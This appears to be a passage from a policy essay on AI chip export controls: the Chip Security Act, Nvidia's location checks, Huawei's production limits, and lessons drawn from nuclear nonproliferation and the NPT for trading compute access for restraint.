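Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. If the president signed that version at the end of December 2026, the deadlines would run as follows:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Commerce requires a mechanism on exported chips | December 2027 |
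| Companies must report failed checks and tampering | December 2027 |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | December 2030 |

In the 2025 version, the first two deadlines were 180 days, and the assessment was due after one year instead of two. That version also obliged Commerce to require suitable stronger mechanisms, while the current one lets Commerce choose whether to require them. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, blames industry pressure for the delays. The deadlines are upper limits, but AI chips will go through at least one new generation before the final deadline.

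Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits. The Super Micro case supports this objection, since the defendants allegedly had time to fill a warehouse with dummy servers. Commerce could choose audits alone and still comply with the law. Another clause would allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. Such a record would be the start of the registry that Belfield and others want.

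The reporting rule is closer to IAEA practice. If a mechanism still could not confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip had not gone to a forbidden country, the company would have to tell BIS, even if nobody had proof of smuggling.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a cosponsor, gave a different account in November. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes his interview with MIT Technology Review, in which he recalls Nvidia's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

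Nvidia's decision a few weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable. But the association has a point about testing, because a tool that works for customers who want to be found may not work against smugglers, and nobody has published a trial against people determined to evade it.

Political support has grown. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures for the first time and gave the last approval the act needed to join the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Senator Elizabeth Warren also supports the act and said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged", Faisal reports. The menu and the deadlines could still change before Congress passes the combined text.

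Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the license before the chip could connect.

### Nvidia's and China's objections

Nvidia's strongest public objection was to controls that could shut a chip down. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog that kill switches and back doors would give hackers and hostile governments a way into the world's computers. He compared them with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and for which officials would have held the keys. A researcher found a flaw in the Clipper chip the next year, and it was never widely adopted.

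The argument is sound for licenses. Anyone who stole the key used to sign the codes could issue licenses to smugglers, and a fault in the licensing service could stop honest customers' machines. Nvidia had a smaller failure of this kind in 2021, when it limited how fast one of its gaming chips could mine cryptocurrency and then, within weeks, mistakenly released a driver that removed the limit.

Reber's objection is much weaker against location checks, which leave the chip running whatever the result. Bloomberg saw the November announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the new requirement concerns where chips are and does not give anyone the power to switch them off.

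China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over "serious security issues" with its H20 chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their own location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied having any back doors or kill switches.

The regulator did not publish proof, and later evidence suggests it was wrong about the H20, which belongs to a generation too old for Fleet Intelligence's signed replies. Beijing also had a commercial reason to steer buyers toward Huawei. But American lawmakers were openly discussing chips that would not start without a license, so Chinese officials did not need to invent the idea. They also could not settle the matter by examining a chip, because an H100 has 80 billion transistors and a switch could be hidden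 in a few thousand of them.

### Whose device it is

IAEA seals are politically acceptable because they belong to neither the inspected state nor its rivals, whereas devices inside chips belong to one side. The state agrees to the seals and can examine them before they are installed, while the agency keeps the keys.

| | IAEA seals and cameras | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | License built into a chip |
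|---|---|---|---|
| Who installs it | IAEA inspectors | The chip's owner, at Nvidia's insistence | The manufacturer |
| Who can examine it | The agency and the host state | Anyone can read the software, but only Nvidia knows the whole chip | In practice, the manufacturer |
| Who gets the results | The agency | The owner, and BIS in an audit | Whoever issues licenses |
| After a failure | Inspectors recount | Nvidia has not said | The chip stops |
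| Could Washington and Beijing both trust it? | Mostly | Not without an outside check | No |

For export control, one-sided devices are often good enough. The US government wants to know that a chip sold to Malaysia has not gone to China, and the Malaysian buyer can accept the check as a condition of the sale. An executive of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped get approval.

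A treaty between the United States and China would need more than controls built into chips, because neither government would trust electronics made by the other country's companies, such as Nvidia or Huawei. The two governments could more easily agree on simple devices outside the chip that engineers from both sides could take apart, such as a fiber seal around a server. A seal would work on any company's hardware. It would show whether someone had removed a chip or reached a recording device, such as the network taps that Cankaya proposes, but it could not record what the chips were doing.

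Seals would be harder to use on servers than on drums of plutonium, because technicians open servers far more often. If 5 percent of chips fail every year, about a third of eight-chip servers will need a repair each year. In a cluster of 20,000 H100s, that is about 840 broken seals a year, or more than two a day. An electronic seal could record when each server was open, but someone would still have to check which chips went back in. For a cluster of that size, the agency might have to keep an inspector on site, an expense that seals are supposed to avoid.

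## Whether denying technology delays rivals or creates them

Registries, seals and location checks work only on chips whose makers cooperate. If China can make enough good chips at home, American officials will no longer be able to count its chips or use their supply as leverage. Jensen Huang thinks export controls hasten this by giving Huawei a protected market, while supporters of the controls think they delay it. Governments faced the same question in the 1970s, when suppliers of nuclear technology cut off India and then Pakistan.

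### India builds its own reactors

India used a research reactor supplied by Canada to make material for the bomb it tested in 1974. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of the test and formally ended it in 1976, leaving a Canadian-designed power reactor in Rajasthan unfinished. The reactor was of a type that runs on natural uranium and needs heavy water, a rare form of water, to slow the neutrons. Indian engineers brought it into service in 1981, 13 years after construction began. Later reactors of the same type were built no faster. The first near Madras took from 1971 to 1984, and the first at Narora took from 1976 to 1991.

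In the mid-1980s India planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. It reached about 2,700. Inexperience probably explains some of the delay, but the cutoff in nuclear trade also hurt finished reactors, because few countries would sell uranium to a state that kept some of its sites closed to inspectors. Around 2008, when the suppliers exempted India from the requirement to open all its sites, its reactors were running at only about half their capacity.

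The weapons program lost much less. India already had the Canadian research reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium. In 1985 it started up Dhruva, a larger research reactor it had built itself. Dhruva could produce enough plutonium for several bombs a year, and IAEA inspectors had no right to visit it because no foreign supplier had attached conditions to it. India tested five more devices in May 1998.

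India waited 24 years between its first nuclear test and its next ones mostly by political choice. In late 1995 American satellites spotted preparations at the test site, Washington protested, and the Indian government called the test off. Diplomatic pressure seems to have delayed the bomb more than the refusal to sell reactors did.

### Pakistan's two routes

Pakistan decided to seek a bomb in 1972, after losing a war with India. It first tried plutonium, and in 1974 a French company agreed to build a reprocessing plant at Chashma that could have handled 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year. France pulled out in 1978 under American pressure.

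A. Q. Khan set up his enrichment laboratory in 1976, using designs he took from the Netherlands, while the French contract was still in force. The usual account, that Pakistan switched to centrifuges after losing the French plant, therefore doesn't quite fit the dates. The loss made centrifuges the main route but did not create the program. Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s and tested its first bombs in May 1998, about two weeks after India's tests that month.

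France's refusal delayed Pakistan's route to plutonium. Pakistan did not start the Khushab reactor, its first source of plutonium outside safeguards, until 1998, twenty years after France withdrew. American pressure was less consistent. Washington cut off aid in 1979 because of the enrichment program, then promised $3.2 billion in aid in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

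Pakistan later became a supplier itself through Khan's network. A buyer that has learned to do without the original suppliers has no reason to follow their rules. In *Beyond Nonproliferation*, Ellis (2001) found that traditional controls had little effect on sales by newer, often poorer suppliers, though the controls might slow those sales or make them more expensive.

### Kemp's cheap centrifuge

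Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly any state can build the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled materials.

Kemp thinks technology stopped being a real barrier to nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, and that governments should work on the reasons states want them. Kemp draws on the history of about twenty national centrifuge programs and on once-secret American and British government studies. Kemp also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries got centrifuges with few people and little technology. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a plant able to make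 one bomb's worth of uranium a year could cost as little as $20 million, fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator.

Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, who study nuclear suppliers, are more skeptical of what states can do alone. According to a summary by Carnegie (2010), the think tank that hosted them, states seeking nuclear weapons rarely develop their programs by themselves and get help from other states, companies or smugglers, as Pakistan did. But Kemp's claim is about what states could do without help, and it is not refuted by the fact that most took help when they could get it.

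A better objection is that building a centrifuge is only part of the job. Libya, the Khan network's largest customer, never had a working plant. Kemp told MIT News that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because of their own institutions, but conceded that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. The political scientist Jacques Hymans calculated in 2012 that successful bomb projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, and later ones about 17. He mostly blamed bad management for the slowdown, but export controls tightened over the same period and may explain part of it.

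### What the threat of sanctions prevented

Most countries that could build a centrifuge never built a bomb. After India's 1974 test, the CIA listed ten countries that might follow. Only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa have built bombs since, according to Asterisk.

Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that American threats explain much of this decline. It draws on a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and detailed studies of the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programs. Miller finds that since the late 1970s, sanctions have deterred states from starting weapons programs but have not stopped programs already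 under way. The states with the most to lose from a break with Washington never began, so the United States imposed sanctions mainly on isolated governments that did not care, which makes the policy look less effective than it was.

The timing is suggestive but has other explanations. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book, Julia Macdonald points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group appeared in the same years, which makes it hard to separate the effect of American sanctions from that of tighter supply. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which was restraining its own allies. The countries that most wanted a bomb may also have started pursuing one before 1980.

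Miller's finding does little to support chip controls. China's chip program began long before the controls, which puts it among the cases where sanctions failed. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) also notes that a government has little reason to hold back if it expects sanctions whatever it does. The chip controls apply to China no matter how it uses the chips. They can still work by limiting supply, but that depends on how many chips China can make.

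### What Huawei can make in 2026

Chips have no equivalent of Kemp's cheap centrifuge. A simple enrichment plant makes the same weapons-grade uranium as an advanced one, only more slowly, but an outdated chip factory makes outdated chips. Kemp's $20 million would buy about 650 AI chips at the roughly $31,000 each paid in the alleged smuggling deals.

Huawei's Ascend chips are the best measure of China's progress. Epoch AI compares their expected output in 2026 with Nvidia's:

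| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| In H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 4-bit operations per second, leading chip of each | 2 quadrillion (Ascend 950) | 13.5 quadrillion (B300) |
| Transistors per square millimeter, best process | 113 million (SMIC) | 224 million (TSMC) |

Huawei's total is a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, it would be only 6 percent.

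The gap in transistor density exists because SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, has no EUV lithography and must print fine circuits in several passes on older equipment. Each pass takes time and can add defects. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, as poor. Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect, and a single defect can ruin a chip. If defects occur at random and average 0.2 per square centimeter, about 26 percent of chips measuring 665 square millimeters will have none, compared with 45 percent of chips measuring 400. Huawei reduced its chip size by almost exactly that much between its 2025 and 2026 designs, probably to get more working chips.

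Memory is an even tighter limit. Before the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects them to use up this stockpile in 2026. It estimates that about 510,000 of this year's Ascend chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory and that only 240,000 have Chinese HBM. The other 750,000 use slower memory, which is better suited to processing a user's question than to generating the answer.

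China's past chip output is a poor guide to what it can make alone. An American official estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis counted 805,000 Ascends. But when engineers took apart Huawei's best chip of that year, they found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. The official may have estimated the capacity of Chinese factories correctly but underestimated the supply from stockpiles and smuggling.

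Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

### Horinger and DeepSeek

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the power of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, then worked out which chips Huawei could have installed. They estimate that it holds about 113,000 Ascends, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. They found only two Chinese sites likely to match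 or slightly exceed Horinger.

The Horinger site uses 170 megawatts and cost about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Its power use works out to 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, compared with about 1.3 for a real H100 in a server. China has plenty of electricity, so it can tolerate the inefficiency. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, describes a report that the developer Z.ai has finished a far larger site for Chinese chips only and switched on part of it. At Horinger's efficiency, filling a gigawatt would take about 480,000 H100 equivalents, or more than half of Huawei's output this year, so Z.ai will probably not fill the site soon.

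Chinese chips are already good enough to run popular models. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. The chips carry a large volume of real user traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives DeepSeek's figures. With inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, the system typically starts to answer in 0.28 seconds and writes about 138 tokens a second for each user. Reusing earlier computation helps a great deal, because the chips process only 2.8 percent of the incoming text afresh.

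Training models on Huawei's Ascend chips is harder than running them. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend, failed even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Still, Shan and Patel (2026) expect in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek will rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. DeepSeek cannot buy the computing it needs elsewhere, and Huawei needs a leading developer to find faults in its software. Nvidia improved its software through the same kind of exchange, so this partnership is the best evidence for Huang's warning.

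Nvidia has also lost much of its Chinese market, although the size of the loss depends on the measure. The company told investors in 2023 that China usually provided 20 to 25 percent of its data-center revenue. Huang has said that its share of China's AI chip market fell from 95 percent to zero. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in China in its latest reported quarter, less than 3 percent of the $89 billion in data-center sales it reported for one quarter of 2026. These figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, so many Chinese engineers are evidently still working on Nvidia hardware.

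### Was it coming anyway?

China began trying to make its own chips before the controls of October 2022. In 2014 the government set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan, and a 2015 industrial plan called for China to make 70 percent of its core components and materials by 2025. Huawei launched its first Ascend chips in 2018. In July 2022, three months before the controls, analysts found that SMIC was already making 7-nanometer chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also dates the effort to years before the AI boom.

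Washington had denied technology to Chinese companies before 2022. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) traces the industry's change in attitude to May 2019, when Washington put Huawei on its trade blacklist and many Chinese technology companies first saw how abruptly they could lose a supplier. China set up a second national chip fund of about 204 billion yuan that October, and a third of 344 billion yuan in 2024.

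Timing alone doesn't show whether denying technology delayed a rival or created one. In April 2015 the United States blocked sales of Intel processors for Chinese supercomputers, and fourteen months later China unveiled the world's fastest supercomputer, built with its own processors. The ban cannot have produced those processors, because they take years to design and the work must have started earlier, but it may have made them more welcome.

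Several kinds of evidence would help separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | If denial caused it | If it was coming anyway | So far |
|---|---|---|---|
| State spending | Jumps after each new control | Grows at a steady pace | Grew throughout, with the largest increase in 2024 |
| Goods that foreigners still sell freely | China advances slowly | China advances about as fast | CXMT has 10 percent of the market for ordinary working memory |
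| Buyers' choices when sales resume | They stay with Chinese chips they learned to use under the controls | They buy whichever chip is better | Unclear, because Beijing limited purchases of the H200 |
| Software work by leading developers | Starts when they can't get Nvidia chips | Starts whenever Chinese chips are good enough | DeepSeek did both |

The third row would be the most useful, but Beijing doesn't let companies choose freely between the H200 and the Ascend 950. If it did, their orders would show how much of Huawei's business depends on the ban. Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

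Most likely, Beijing would have paid for the factories anyway, and the controls brought them customers such as DeepSeek. Those customers matter less to Huawei's sales than Huang suggests, at least for now. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home. Because Huawei sells everything it makes, it would lose few orders if Nvidia returned. It would also lose some of the attention of engineers like DeepSeek's, which could hurt it more over time.

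Allowing sales would also strengthen Chinese AI immediately. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, are consistent with this, totaling fewer than three million H100 equivalents for 2026 through 2028. Washington would be accepting a large, certain gain for China now in exchange for a possible slowdown in Huawei's progress later.

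Banning exports of chipmaking machines and memory poses less of a dilemma than banning finished chips. A ban on finished chips sends buyers to Huawei, while a ban on EUV machines and HBM limits how many of those buyers Huawei can serve. Nuclear suppliers made a similar distinction when they sold reactor fuel but refused to sell enrichment plants. The equipment bans also push China to develop its own machines, but experts doubt that it will have a working EUV machine within a decade.

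### What a delay is worth

A delayed bomb program can end before it produces a bomb. Libya gave up its program while it was still trying to build an enrichment plant, and South Korea and Taiwan dropped theirs under American pressure. Delay was valuable because it left time for governments, alliances and threats to change. China is unlikely to lose interest in AI while export controls delay its access to better chips.

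The controls have kept China behind a frontier that keeps moving, but they have not kept it from being able to do training runs of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which several governments thought a run deserved scrutiny. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since 2024. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger, which is a lead of about 27 months at that pace. But if Horinger's chips sustained about 40 percent of their rated speed, the share assumed earlier for H100s, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days.

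A two-year lag in data centers does not mean a two-year lag in models. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Smuggled and rented chips, better algorithms and distillation probably explain much of why the lag in models is shorter. The chip shortage more firmly limits how many copies of those models Chinese companies can run and how many experiments their researchers can try.

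A four-month lead may still be useful. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, its owner could help companies repair them before rivals have a similar model. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a developer with 25 times as much compute could run far more of them, and a short lead might grow. But a government that does nothing with those months will still have lost its companies sales and made a competitor more determined.

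The memory controls have barely begun to affect Huawei, because its stockpile let it continue for two years as if they did not exist. Epoch AI's model implies that Huawei's output should fall or stall in 2027 unless it finds more foreign HBM or keeps using slower memory. If output instead rises sharply using only Chinese parts, the controls will have delayed Huawei for less time than their supporters hoped.

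## Whether access to compute can be traded for restraint

Under nuclear nonproliferation policy, suppliers refused some sales but also offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Proposals for AI hardware often include a similar offer, usually chips or computing in return for accepting rules. Whether this would work depends on why states accepted the nuclear offer, and on whether a supplier could take compute back from a state that broke the agreement.

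### The terms of the NPT

The trade appears in five of the eleven articles in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text that the UN's disarmament office publishes:

- Article II: States without nuclear weapons promise not to receive them, make them or seek help in making them.
- Article III: These states accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The safeguards must avoid hampering their economic development.
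- Article IV: Every member keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Members that can help others with it must do so, with developing countries especially in mind.
- Article VI: All members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, promise to negotiate in good faith toward an early end to the arms race and toward disarmament.
- Article X: A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other members and the UN Security Council.

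The treaty defines the duties of states without nuclear weapons much more precisely than those of states with them. Article III gives states without weapons 18 months from the start of talks to bring a safeguards agreement into force. Article VI, on disarmament, has no deadline, and no body decides whether states are negotiating in good faith.

Leaving the treaty is also easy. North Korea suspended its 1993 withdrawal notice one day before it took effect, so when it withdrew in January 2003, it argued that it had to give only one more day's notice. The treaty does not require a departing state to return what it bought as a member, and the state keeps what it learned.

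### What states got for signing

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, long before anyone drafted the Nonproliferation Treaty, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for peaceful use. The resulting agency, the IAEA, never became the large uranium bank he described, but the United States and the Soviet Union later supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries.

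Civilian nuclear assistance sometimes helped countries build weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programs. But Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, found that countries with nuclear power programs were not significantly more likely to get the bomb, partly because such programs attract scrutiny and give a government more to lose.

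The IAEA's own aid is modest. Its technical cooperation program supports cancer treatment, pest control, water management and similar work in about 150 countries, with a voluntary fund of roughly €100 million a year. The agency can withdraw this help. In 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions, its Board cut 22 of 55 projects involving Iran, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

Countries acquire power reactors through agreements between governments. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave up all enrichment and reprocessing on its territory, whoever supplied the uranium. This went much further than the usual American consent rules, and American officials came to call it the "gold standard". South Korean companies then built four reactors at Barakah, which supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. Taiwan has accepted similar terms, but Saudi Arabia has long resisted them.

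A country that gives up enrichment must trust others to keep selling it fuel. To reduce that risk, the IAEA opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan in 2017 with $150 million from donors including the United States, the European Union, the UAE and a private charity. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill one large reactor. An IAEA member can buy from it if its normal supply fails for political reasons and it is meeting its safeguards obligations. The buyer does not have to renounce enrichment first. No state has publicly drawn on the bank so far.

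### The promise that went unkept

India refused to join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty partly because it let five states keep nuclear weapons while barring everyone else from having them. After India's 1998 tests, a senior Indian official called this "nuclear apartheid".

Members without nuclear weapons had expected the inequality to shrink. In 1995 they gave up their best leverage by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely. The original text also allowed an extension for a fixed period, after which the nuclear powers would have had to ask for another.

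The world's stock of nuclear weapons fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. At the NPT's review conference that spring, the five nuclear-weapon states forced the removal of a call for them to begin disarmament negotiations, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the final draft also dropped the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep the weapons indefinitely. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers not to assume that others would keep their promises regardless.

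The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, though disarmament was not the direct cause. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* attributes the 2026 failure to a dispute between the United States and Iran over wording about Iran. Russia blocked the 2022 document over references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupies, and the United States blocked the 2015 one over a proposed conference on the Middle East.

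Only North Korea has ever announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Most members seem to get enough from the treaty to put up with the broken promise. The main benefit is probably having neighbors without the bomb rather than getting reactors, since most members have no reactors.

### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

No government has come closer to a formal bargain over AI chips than the Biden administration did with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three groups:

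| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and the UAE | Capped, with exceptions |
| Bottom | China, Russia, Iran and other states under US arms embargoes | Licenses normally refused |

Each country in the middle tier could import 790 million TPP by default through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that a separate exception for small orders also let a buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year. That is about 1,700 H100s, enough for most universities and businesses.

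A government could double its national cap by giving Washington security assurances. A company could apply for a much larger allowance of its own if it met American standards for guarding its data centers and model weights, reported regularly and limited its dependence on Chinese suppliers. Cloud companies from top-tier countries could build data centers in middle-tier countries if they kept at least 75 percent of their AI computing in the top tier and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

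The rule required middle-tier states to guard the chips but did not require them to give up any use of the chips. Its default cap only weakly limited training, because 50,000 H100s in one cluster could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. It mainly limited how much of the world's computing could move abroad.

Countries objected to the tiers they were assigned. The rule put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle tier, although the EU is a single market, and the European Commission protested. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) quotes the department as calling the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* gives the administration's main argument,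 that blanket limits could push allies and emerging markets toward Chinese suppliers. That danger was probably smaller than officials suggested, since Huawei still can't meet demand for its AI chips at home.

The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. In May 2026 GAO decided that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 but kept its worldwide reach over chips made abroad with American technology.

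### Selling the whole system instead

The Trump administration chose instead to sell more. In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program for exporting complete AI systems. Groups of companies would propose packages of chips, data-center equipment, models, security measures and applications, and the government would support the chosen ones with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Exporters still had to obey the export rules, but the buyer's government did not have to renounce anything. Washington hoped the world would come to run on American technology.

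The Gulf became the main test. President Trump toured the region the same week his administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its centerpiece, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that state-backed G42 is developing with American partners, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). Saudi Arabia's state-backed Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

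In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for each of the two companies. At about 54,000 TPP a chip, each license allowed up to 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country by default. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the licenses came with strict security and reporting terms, and that the department withheld them until the UAE fulfilled its promises to invest in the United States. By July 2026 only a first batch of chips had reached G42.

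That month BIS moved the UAE into the export category it uses for close allies. No other Middle Eastern state has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). BIS's rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, import advanced AI chips without a license. Other buyers in the country still need a license or a place on the approved list. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027, and the two must apply again unless they have become American companies by then.

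According to a Just Security article, Washington got very little for this. Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become mostly American-owned, but the UAE made no visible new commitments on security or its ties to China. The article also mentions financial links between Trump's family and G42's royal owner, and suggests that a change of leadership in Washington could endanger the decision.

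One of its criticisms is now out of date. The earlier licenses limited Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centers, and those limits lapsed in July. However, approvals under the July rule do not override BIS's end-use requirements, which now include the November control on renting chips to Chinese companies. G42 can therefore import chips without a license only if it does not plan to rent large numbers of them to Chinese companies.

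Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* had recommended that Washington demand more, arguing that only the United States could supply advanced chips at scale, so it could set clear conditions and win concessions. Washington did win investment, but that does not limit what the UAE may do with the chips.

### "Chips for Peace" and "NPT+"

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) takes its name from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program. According to Hatz's summary, members of the proposed arrangement would commit to regulating their own most advanced AI, sharing the benefits of AI widely, and jointly restricting the supply of chips and other essential inputs to states outside it.

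Sharing AI could be safer than sharing reactors. A research reactor can make plutonium as well as medical isotopes, so Atoms for Peace could not give countries the means to make one without the other. A government can offer another country medical advice, translation or software from an AI model over the internet while keeping the chips and the weights. But this makes the offer worth less to the recipient, which gets a service but no industry of its own.

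Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) use "NPT+" for a regime that, like the nuclear system, combines nonproliferation with shared norms on use. Most states are not allowed to have nuclear weapons, and no state has used one in war since 1945. Under NPT+, states with the most advanced AI would keep it but accept limits on how they used it. Presidents Biden and Xi took a small step in this direction in November 2024, when they agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the norm is fragile. Negotiators at the 2026 NPT conference removed a mention of human control over nuclear weapons that had appeared in an early draft.

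Unlike the Diffusion Rule, NPT+ would offer weaker states some restraint by stronger ones. The NPT+ paper acknowledges that a club of advanced states could still deepen global inequality, which critics also say of the nuclear regime. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would require less than NPT+, because any state with certified AI regulation could import chips.

### Fuel runs out, but chips keep working

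A power reactor needs new fuel every year or two to replace about a third of its core. Under a fuel lease, the supplier provides the fuel and takes it back once it is spent, along with the plutonium in it. Russia does this for Iran's Bushehr reactor, so Western governments have worried much less about Bushehr than about Iran's enrichment plants. At Akkuyu in Turkey, Russia went further and arranged to build, own and run the plant.

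Rented compute is similar to leased fuel, and an American company's data center in Abu Dhabi is similar to Akkuyu. A compute supplier can cut off service much faster than a reactor runs out of fuel, as the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic showed.

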